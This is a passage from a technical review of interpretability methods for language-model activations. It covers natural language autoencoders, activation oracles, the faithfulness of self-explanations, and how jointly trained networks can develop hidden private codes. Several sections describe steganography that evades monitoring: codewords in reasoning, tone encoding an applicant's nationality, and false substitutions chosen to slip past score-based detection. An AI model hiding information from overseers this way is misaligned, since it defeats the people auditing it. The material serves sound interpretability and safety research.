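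Zhang and Turner then compared this NLA with one that had a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text, with instructions to give partial credit leniently. Zhang and Turner call the true claims "plausible".

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
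| FVE of the whole NLA, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false summaries were much worse for reconstruction at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap with hardly any gain in accuracy. The normal NLA became less accurate during the same training. In contrast with Carthage, a false statement that changes with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

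One test passage was about exercises and broke off mid-word at "exer". The normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people. The other NLA described a book about the design of exercise books for rehabilitation. Both got the general subject and the final "exer" right, but nearly everything else wrong.

The study is limited by its small, dated model (Qwen2.5-7B), its small training set, and its use of a language model for all the judging. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower FVE, about 0.61, so a larger model may be less prone to this problem. The false summaries also weren't entirely false, because Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. For example, its summary of the arpillera advertisement correctly gave the advertisement's last word as "wheat", then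 invented a digression about Japanese pottery. A judge that scores whole claims would presumably give little credit for a correct quotation inside a false sentence, but the reconstructor can still use the quotation.

### How much the final token contributes

The first cause Zhang and Turner propose is that these few correct words are enough to rebuild the activation. The final token is likely to matter because the activation is the model's state at that token. *some observations about nla explanations* tested this with the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B and 40,000 tokens from ordinary text and chats. Almost all the explanations the author read had three short paragraphs. The first described the kind of document, the second quoted some of the surrounding text, and the third described the final token. This format probably comes from the warm start.

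Removing the first two paragraphs raised the reconstruction error only a little, while removing the third raised it much more. The reconstructor had been trained on complete explanations, so some of the increase could come from the unfamiliar format. But Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, and it reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the 0.70 of their normal NLA.

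A reconstructor can score well from the end of the input alone, without an explanation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B reached an FVE of 0.64 from only the last 12 tokens of the text. An NLA could therefore score well by recovering a short stretch of text and making up the rest of its explanation.

The same pattern appeared in a quick follow-up to Zhang and Turner's study, in which the warm start taught the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when it received the exact tokens, but the verbalizer was bad at recovering them, so the whole NLA began at 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, the same as a normal NLA trained for comparison, but the verbalizer still didn't quote accurately. For a text about paleo recipes that broke off at "macaron", it invented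 a passage about vegetarian paleo cooking that ended with "macaroni and macaron".

The final token matters more for some activations than for others. In the Gemma data, activations at full words were easy to rebuild, while those at spaces and punctuation were hard. A word like "rhythmic" already suggests what the model is representing, but a space can occur in almost any context. At a space, the reconstructor presumably has to rely more on the rest of the explanation, where most of the mistakes are.

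### Why a near miss can score well

Zhang and Turner's second proposed cause is that the reconstructor can learn how the false statements relate to the text. Claude's false summaries were about the right subject, and the verbalizer learned to write them almost as easily as the normal ones. The false statements could also relate to the text in ways people can't see, in which case they would work partly as a code. But ordinary similarity in meaning is enough to explain why a wrong name can help.

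Suppose an activation from a text about a Korean king is the sum of two parts. One part is the same for every Korean king and has a squared length of 0.8. The other is specific to each king and has a squared length of 0.2. All these parts are at right angles to one another, there are many possible kings, and the mean activation over all kinds of text is zero.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
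|---|---|---|
| No information about the subject | The mean | 1.0 |
| The wrong king, taken literally | Shared part plus the wrong king's part | 0.4 |
| "A Korean king" | Shared part only | 0.2 |
| The right king, taken literally | Shared part plus the right king's part | 0 |

The wrong name removes 60% of the error, but the vaguer true statement does better. We might therefore expect training to teach the verbalizer to be vague when it doesn't know the name. The problem is that the reconstructor is training too, and it can learn how far to trust the names. If the verbalizer names the right king with probability *p*, the best reconstruction is the shared part plus *p* times the named king's part. The average error is then

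0.2 × (1 − *p*²)

With *p* at 0.1, this is 0.198, slightly less than the 0.2 for "a Korean king". So a verbalizer that is wrong nine times out of ten still gets a slightly better average score by guessing a name than by writing "a Korean king". If its guesses are no better than chance, naming a king barely worsens its score, because the reconstructor treats every Korean king's name as "a Korean king".

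This may explain why training doesn't eliminate false names even though true ones help more. If the verbalizer can't read the true name from the activation, its alternative to a false name is a vaguer description, which scores no better. Real activations are much messier than this example, but the example fits Anthropic's finding that related false claims help more than unrelated ones.

### Swapping the names and numbers

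In a preliminary 2026 experiment described in a forum post, a researcher tested how much an NLA relies on specific details. The researcher trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, and its FVE rose from 0.185 to 0.413. A language model judged about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations to be unsupported by the input. Ten language-model judges also compared explanations from before and after reinforcement learning and preferred the later ones 54.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

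The researcher then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and ran both versions through the same reconstructor. One rewrite replaced the specifics with others of the same kind, so "Bing Maps" became a payment service and Redmond became Austin. The other kept the specifics but changed the topic and style, so a "technical geospatial context" became a "financial accounting scenario".

| What the rewrite changed | Change in FVE, new NLA | Change in FVE, Anthropic's released NLAs |
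|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers and quotations | −0.219 | −0.394 |
| Topic and style | −0.072 | −0.103 |

Replacing the specifics cut the new NLA's FVE by about half, roughly three times as much as changing the topic did. The original details were mostly false, but they were apparently much closer to the truth than their replacements. For example, "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" both suggest a text about Microsoft, even if the text mentions neither.

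The experiment probably overstates how much the false details contribute. A replacement name removes whatever information the old one carried and also points the reconstructor towards something else. In the Gemma experiment, replacing a paragraph with one from another explanation consistently hurt reconstruction more than deleting it. The rewrite also replaced true specifics as well as false ones. Quotations counted as specifics, so some of the damage may have come from changing a correct quotation of the final token. Deleting only the false details would be a better test.

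The result also seems to conflict with an audit in which Dingeto changed one claim at a time and detected an effect for only about 2% of the claims. Both findings can be right if the details overlap. Changing "Redmond" has little effect while "Bing Maps" still points to Microsoft, but changing both removes the clue.

### Rewarding names that appear in the source

Since the specifics seemed to matter so much, the forum researcher tried to make them accurate instead of removing them. The new reward included the share of an explanation's names and numbers that appeared in the source text. If an explanation mentioned "Jake" and "17" but the source contained only "Jake", this share was 0.5.

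| Further training steps | Share found in the source | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The share more than tripled on text the NLA had not trained on, and FVE rose slightly. The ten judges now preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. So this NLA did not need the false names to reconstruct activations as well as it did. The verbalizer could have used more accurate names, but the original reward did too little to encourage them.

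This is encouraging, but it is one experiment on one model, and the NLA's FVE was low. FVE also tends to rise with further training, so it might have risen more without the new reward.

Exact matching is also a crude measure of truth. An explanation that copies a name from the source can get a perfect score even if its claim about that person is false. Mentioning fewer names can also raise the share that match. And the reward discourages the verbalizer from naming anything the model represents but the text doesn't contain, such as a secret word or a planned rhyme, which is often what an auditor most wants to find.

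A language-model judge can check whole claims instead of matching names. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a short final phase of training with such a judge made claims about the text substantially more accurate in all three training runs for Qwen3-8B. The main drawback was that the explanations became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added directly to the model's activations.

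## Can the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a hidden code?

A verbalizer and its reconstructor train together on the same loss, so they can develop an unplanned private code in which they use a word in a way nobody else would understand. Suppose that early in training, the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" slightly more often for stories set in a forest. The reconstructor learns to move its output towards forests whenever it reads "mirror". Writing "mirror" for a forest now lowers the error, so reinforcement learning makes it more common, and the reconstructor comes to rely on it more.

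A private code is different from confabulation. When a verbalizer names the wrong Korean king, the name keeps its ordinary meaning, so anyone who knows Korean history would still get roughly the right idea of the text. In the private code, "mirror" makes an outsider think of mirrors, and only the reconstructor can use it to recover the forest. Both are false details in a fluent paragraph, so counting false statements can't distinguish them. Testing with a reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer can, because the wrong king's name should improve its reconstruction but "mirror" should not.

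The relabelling argument showed that a perfect reconstruction score is compatible with such a code. It did not show that training produces one.

### Hidden information in earlier systems

CycleGAN is an image model that learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photos and maps. One network, *F*, turns a photo *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photo. Two further networks check that the results look like real maps and photos. Training also minimises a round-trip error:

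‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The designers hoped *F* would carry information about the photo in the visible content of the map, for example by drawing a building where the photo shows one. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that *F* also hid details of the photo in a faint, high-frequency pattern that people can hardly see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that a map's flat colours cannot hold everything in an aerial photo, but the hidden pattern let *G* recover the photo anyway. Requiring the output to look like a map did not prevent this. The KL penalty in natural language autoencoder (NLA) training has a similar role, since it keeps the text close to what the warm-started verbalizer would write.

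Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) warned in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that interpretability methods can also learn to encode a model's prediction in the explanation. For example, a method might highlight one word in a film review, and a second model might predict the rating from that word alone. If they train together, the method could highlight "the" in good reviews and "a" in bad ones. The second model would then always predict the rating correctly, even though the highlighted word would not explain it.

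### An early warning about activations

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows. It describes a predictor that forecasts what a security camera will show and a reporter that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The main worry is that the reporter will learn to say what a person would believe instead of what the predictor knows. A footnote discusses a problem close to that of private codes. A model of the world could keep its familiar parts but change what they mean, which would be even worse if people didn't notice. But the footnote is about a single model, not two networks that train together.

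The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest for solutions. In one popular family of proposals, the reporter earned a reward when its answers helped a second model, most often to guess the predictor's activations. That is almost exactly the objective of an NLA. The first objection in the center's *ELK prize results* is that the reporter could pass information to the second model through its phrasing and syntax without changing the meaning of its answers. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't answer.

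Some proposals tried to prevent this by removing information that wasn't part of an answer's meaning, or by requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter might still hide information in details that no observation could confirm or rule out, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It regarded this as a more pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in this way. The objection also applies to an NLA, because its explanations contain many details that a reader can't check.

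### Comparing readers

Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography. Traditional tests compare a suspicious text with texts known to be harmless, but nobody has such a collection for what language models write. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare readers instead. The receiver may know a code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the message, and the steganographic gap is the difference in how much the message helps them:

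gap = (receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's gain. It is 0 when the message helps both equally and 1 when it helps only the receiver.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to track a series of coin flips while using codewords in their written reasoning. One model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of a model that knew only some of the codewords by 37 points. The gap was 15 points, or 0.29 when normalised. For a model that knew none of the codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92.

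The result depends on the sentinel and the task. When the researchers gave a sentinel more time to reason, it worked out more of the codewords and the gap shrank. In another experiment, they enciphered the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero for solving maths problems, but large for noticing remarks about being tested.

A signal can also be hidden from people but readable by other models. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a tone that depended on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning the nationality. The original model, without this training, predicted the loan decisions from these summaries just as accurately, at 88%. The gap was not positive because any capable reader could use the tone, though a person might overlook it.

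These experiments concern text that a model writes for its own use, but the measure also applies to NLAs. The verbalizer's own reconstructor is the receiver, an independently trained reconstructor is the sentinel, and the task is to rebuild the activation.

### Rewriting the explanation

Anthropic paraphrased, reordered and translated explanations to look for codes in their exact wording or in the order of their points. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) dropped only slightly, which is evidence against such codes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the drops didn't grow as training went on.

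Two other rewrites reduced FVE much more. One removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Their effect may have grown late in training. Both rewrites remove information, which should lower FVE even without a hidden code, so the drop isn't clear evidence of one.

The warm start seems to matter, since some early runs without it produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably lead to hidden codes, though they have not seen any in their later runs.

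Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score below is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
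| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor therefore depends mainly on the content words and to some extent on their order. If it were reading a code based on spelling or punctuation, changes to those features would affect the reconstruction more than changes to the words or their order.

But a code can also depend on which content words the verbalizer chooses. If "mirror" stands for a forest, a paraphrase may keep "mirror" or change it to "looking glass", and a French translation will contain "miroir". A reconstructor that responds to meaning will probably still read any of these as a forest. Paraphrasing and translation are meant to preserve what the text says, so they also preserve any code that works by saying false things.

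Anwar and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that paraphrase a model's reasoning, since some codes are known to survive paraphrasing. A paraphrase can also lose legitimate content, which would falsely suggest a code.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that its NLAs don't depend on a code in the surface form of the text. Replacing the reconstructor also tests for other kinds of code. Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from another model family worked about as well with Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own did. This is evidence against a hidden code in that NLA, but only for the task he gave them.

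### Changing one claim at a time

A private code requires false wording that the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto measured this reliance in his audit of the Qwen NLA, counting a claim as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a threshold. The figure of about 2% is for a threshold of 0.05. It was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Random noise in the measurement was mostly below 0.017.

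Dingeto used language models to make the edits, which had to be precise. One model made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often also rewrote the text around the claim, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The model he used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

But the test is not very sensitive, so 2% is only a lower bound. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, a reconstruction-based test found it only 28% of the time.

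Overlapping details could explain why this effect is much smaller than the one in the name-swap experiment. Suppose an explanation contains ten clues to the subject of a text, and the reconstruction is the average of the directions they suggest. At first, all ten suggest the correct direction. We then change some of them to suggest another subject, whose direction is at right angles to the correct one.

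| Clues changed | Cosine with the activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.000 |

With one clue changed, the reconstruction is 0.9 of the right direction plus 0.1 of the wrong one, so the cosine is 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.994. The drop of 0.006 is below all three thresholds. If we tested the claims one at a time, we would conclude that none of the ten is grounded, even though together they determine the whole reconstruction.

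Real reconstructors don't average clues this neatly, and the name-swap experiment used a different NLA and much broader edits. Changing two claims, then five, then ten in the same explanation would show how much of the discrepancy comes from overlap. The calculation also shows that the test could miss a code spread over many words, because changing one of them may have almost no effect.

### Private codes in synthetic stories

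With ordinary text, it is hard to know which facts an activation contains. Dingeto therefore generated simple stories from templates and trained small language models on them. In one set, each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took the activation after the name, place and object had appeared, so it could not contain the activity or the ending, which came later.

He then trained small NLAs on these activations. They scored between 0.71 and 0.86 overall, and always filled in all five details confidently. In one example, the explanation scored 0.94:

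| Detail | Story | Explanation | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | Forest | Market | 0.10 |
| Object | Compass | Mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet read) | Juggle | Paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet read) | Bead | Shell | 0.00 |

Three false details affected the reconstruction, but the only true one hardly did. The largest effect came from "paint", although the target model had not yet reached the activity. The verbalizer seems to have used this part of the sentence to pass other information to the reconstructor. This is much like the dark side of the moon in the Alignment Research Center's objection, because the activation contains no information about the activity and the verbalizer can fill it in with anything.

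Dingeto found false wording of this kind in all five standard training runs, three on these stories and two on a set about a marketplace. For the details that carried a code, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

False wording that affects the reconstruction could be close to the truth rather than a code, so he repeated the test with a reconstructor that had never seen the audited NLA's explanations. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop probably wasn't due to the new reconstructor being worse at reading. A third reconstructor, trained on differently worded templates, gave nearly the same result.

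The overall score was also 0.17 to 0.38 lower with the independent reconstructor. Because the score is 0 at chance, this drop is essentially a steganographic gap with reconstruction as the task.

This is strong evidence that joint training can produce private codes without anyone rewarding them directly. It is weaker evidence about how common they are in large NLAs. The toy verbalizers learned in their warm start to describe the whole story, including details the activation couldn't contain, and the fixed sentence left them little to vary except word choice. A real verbalizer can leave out a detail or describe the activation in many other ways. Dingeto attributes the Qwen NLA's ungrounded details mainly to missing information in the activation and does not report a private code in it.

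He did find a similar pattern in an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The words in its explanations were grounded 48% of the time but true only 6% of the time. The words that were grounded but not true might be codes, though some could be near misses.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to solve the problem by training the target model to produce activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed information from the activations instead of making it easier to read, because the reconstructions leave out some of what the activations contain. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims didn't help either. The reward rose because the verbalizer reorganised its sentences, while the share of grounded claims stayed the same.

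His alternative, RECAP, also trains the target model, but with correct answers from outside the NLA. It adds simple linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the activation, such as the place in a story or whether a certain word appeared recently. The training loss becomes

language-modelling loss + *w* × (error of the added predictors)

where *w* sets how much the added predictors matter. The target model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear predictor can read. No text passes between the activation and the predictor, so they can't develop a code in the wording.

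In the synthetic stories, newly trained linear probes could read the chosen facts perfectly, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. For the story about Mia, the new explanation correctly gave the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by about a third. The explanation still invented an ending, but changing the ending did not affect the score. In a small follow-up, choosing even one of the facts prevented codes in the others. Dingeto expected the codes to move to the remaining details and doesn't know why they didn't.

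The results were weaker for Pythia-160M. He chose 64 words and trained the model to track whether each had appeared in the recent text. The share of words in the explanations that were true rose from 6% to 44%. But the share that were grounded still exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points, down from 42, so false wording still influenced the reconstruction. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap between what the activation contained and what the verbalizer wrote.

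Probes worked much better. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, a probe on the RECAP model scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also tested deliberate deception by replacing a true word with whichever false one lowered the reconstruction score least. The drop was about 87% smaller than with a random false word, which made the deception hard to detect from the score. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

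With 64 words, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero and corresponds to a drop of about 1% in the geometric mean probability of the correct next token. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a drop of about 13% to 18% in that probability. The added predictors also have to stay in use, because most of the benefit disappeared after 250 steps of further training without them. Applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

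RECAP's main limitation is that someone has to choose the facts in advance. The RECAP probe was no better than the ordinary one for words outside the chosen set, and an auditor interested in words inside the set could use the probe directly, without the NLA's explanation. Much of an NLA's appeal is that it can mention things nobody thought to look for, and RECAP offers no protection against private codes for those things. RECAP also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the stored information, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

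## Does the explanation add anything to what a reader could guess?

A decoder can rebuild an activation, or predict a decision, even when the explanation adds nothing. It may have the original input, it may be able to guess from general knowledge, or the explanation may simply state the answer. In their test of code descriptions, Allamanis and colleagues replaced each description with an empty to-do comment to measure how accurate guessing alone would be. Studies of activations often lack such a baseline, but researchers who study explanations of models' decisions have used one for years.

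### Predicting a model's decisions

An explanation of a model's decision should help a reader predict what the model will decide, a property called simulatability. Suppose a bank's model has approved or rejected 100 loan applications. A reader predicts 60 of the decisions correctly from the applications alone, and 87 when also given the model's explanations. The explanations added 27 percentage points, so the 87% on its own would overstate their value.

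Even the 27 points may be too generous. An explanation such as "I rejected this because the income is too low" gives away the decision, so the reader will get it right even if income played no part. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, control for this by checking whether the reader can predict the decision from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation leaks. They average the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and give the two groups equal weight:

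gain = correct(x, e) − correct(x)

LAS = ½ × (average gain with leaking explanations + average gain with the others)

Here correct(x, e) is 1 if the reader correctly predicts the decision from the input *x* and the explanation *e*, and 0 otherwise. The second term, correct(x), is defined the same way for a reader who sees only the input. In the loan example, suppose 80 of the explanations leak.

| Explanations | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Average gain |
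|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | 0.35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 87 | 0.27 |

The adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.05)/2, or 0.15. The 80 leaking explanations dominate the raw gain, so it doesn't show that the other 20 made the reader's guesses slightly worse.

Most explanations leak. Using the language model T5 as the reader, Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a commonsense quiz and 97% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They don't count a leak as a fault in itself. For a quiz question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, a generated explanation that they are "likely to be exhausted" nearly repeats the answer. It still helped, because the reader had failed to guess the answer from the question alone.

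However, the adjustment is only partial. In the leaking group, the reader is nearly always right once it has the explanation, so the gain mostly reflects how hard the decisions were to guess without it. A model that states its decision and makes up a reason can still do well on that half of the score.

### Changing the question

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked the reader to predict the model's answer to a different question, which made leaks of the original answer much less useful. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation fails the test if the model says they can't.

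In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly isn't hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and gave correct background, but it led the reader to the wrong prediction.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write changed versions of the original question, then discarded those for which the explanation implied no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's prediction matched the model's answer. With human readers and a set of yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, so the measure can detect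 a bad explanation.

People's ratings of the explanations' plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed moderately well with one another. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations predictive.

A precision of 80% includes whatever the reader could have guessed without the explanation. Two later studies, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), measure this directly by having the reader predict the answer to the changed question first without the explanation and then with it.

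Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Each changed question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers. They knew the original answer in both phases, so an explanation gained nothing by repeating it. The score is

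(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the reader's errors.

Every model's explanations improved readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed between 11% and 37% of their errors. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five readers were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

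So self-explanations pass the test, by a modest margin and with some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps a reader predict the model's answers. This is a weaker standard than being true of the model's computation, because an accurate summary of the model's habits would also meet it, whatever process produced the answers.

### Questions that don't need the activation

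Text read from activations needs the same baseline. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two verbalization methods that predate natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model as it processes a prompt, with no extra training. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of every token in the input. Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

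Li and colleagues started with a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that these methods succeed. The target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
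|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as both methods, which shows that the benchmark can't detect whether the verbalizers used or ignored what the target model knew. A verbalizer that recovered only the words "United States" could supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

To test whether the questions could be answered from input text recovered from the activations, the researchers trained another model to recover that text and had an ordinary Llama answer from it. With the activations of every token, this method was about as accurate as LIT on average. With a single activation, the recovered text was poorer, and the method matched Patchscopes on about half of the six kinds of question.

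### Facts that only one model knows

A fairer test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and countries of origin, and trained target models on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a guess based on the name would often be right, and LIT identified the country 72% of the time. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes, which the names suggested, better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned.

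In a third version, both the names and the attributes were invented. The researchers then varied which of the two models had learned the facts. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of attribute.

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row is the most damaging because the target model had no information about these people, so a verbalizer that reported only the target's information would have scored no better than chance. Chance accuracy is above zero because the last two rows used a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and Patchscopes also gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer. But accuracy was no higher when the target did have the information.

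The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret, because they may not reflect a failure of the verbalizer. When both models had learned the facts, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the activations may not have held the facts in an easily readable form.

These results also don't necessarily apply to NLAs. Torrielli and colleagues' verbalizers named secret words that only the fine-tuned copies had learned. In another study, explanations of Qwen3-8B's activations were better evidence for some questions than the source text. Any statement could still come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, so the experimenter has to rule that out each time.

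### Text inversion in activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the question-answering approach to arbitrary questions about a model's activations in *Activation Oracles*. They trained oracles on questions about system prompts, on yes-or-no classification tasks, and on predicting the text before or after an activation. The last task needs no human labels and made up about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples. According to Anthropic, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, such as finding a model's secret word.

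An oracle with this training is good at recovering nearby text. If that text mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle can report that the model is "uncertain about modular arithmetic" without detecting any uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and describes several tests in which recovering the text can't help the oracle.

One test used pairs of problems in which one version was missing information. For example, a question about a swimming pool gave its dimensions (25 by 10 metres) in one version and only its area in the other. The model's answers to both versions contained identical neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations for one of these phrases and was asked whether the problem was missing information. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never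 identified what was missing. No probe showed that the activations at these phrases contained the difference, so the failure may be partly due to the choice of tokens.

Another test has a better control. Qwen3-32B changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference and justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle scored 0.60 at detecting this from the whole response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier on the same activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

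The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. This fell to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer used a keyword from just before those tokens.

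The oracle's own abilities are a separate problem. In one small experiment on topics that Chinese models avoid, the oracle revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them. Qwen3-8B's oracle has also written good solutions to mathematics problems from activations over the problem's text, and did so just as often when the target model had got the answer badly wrong. It had apparently recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself, which Chalnev had warned a verbalizer might do. Anthropic illustrates this concern with an oracle that infers from several clues that a user is Irish, although the target model never drew that conclusion.

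In narrower settings, oracles do find things that the text doesn't show. When researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the output still looked normal to another language model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant reductions in vague and invented answers after training on questions chosen so that text inversion wouldn't answer them.

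### Explanations written without the activation

An NLA also has to pass its information through a reconstructor, but this does not fully guard against guessing. In a test of NLAs on school competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote explanations from the problem statements alone. Sonnet saw ten sample explanations to learn the style, but never an activation. For each activation, the researchers ran ten of Sonnet's explanations through the NLA's reconstructor. The best of the ten produced about as accurate a reconstruction as the verbalizer's own explanation, although a single one usually did worse.

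Picking the best of ten explanations requires the real activation, so the winning text carries some information about it. But a choice among ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Nearly everything else in the text came from the problem statement and Sonnet's general knowledge. Sonnet had also never trained with the reconstructor, so its explanations could do this well without a private code between the two models.

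This was an easy test for blind explanations in one respect, because the NLAs reconstructed these activations poorly. The one for Qwen2.5-7B did worse than guessing the average activation over the problems. Blind explanations might fall further behind on text where an NLA does well. Anyone who reports a fraction of variance explained (FVE) could run the same comparison. If the real explanations reached an FVE of 0.75 and blind ones reached 0.70, the verbalizer's access to the activation would have removed only a sixth of the error left by the blind explanations.

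This baseline can only go so far, because the target model computes each activation from the text with fixed weights, and someone with the text and the model can reproduce the activation exactly. Given enough computation, the text alone is always a perfect explanation by the standard of reconstruction. An explanation adds something only for a reader who can't work out from the text what the model will do with it, and measuring that requires a test of behaviour.

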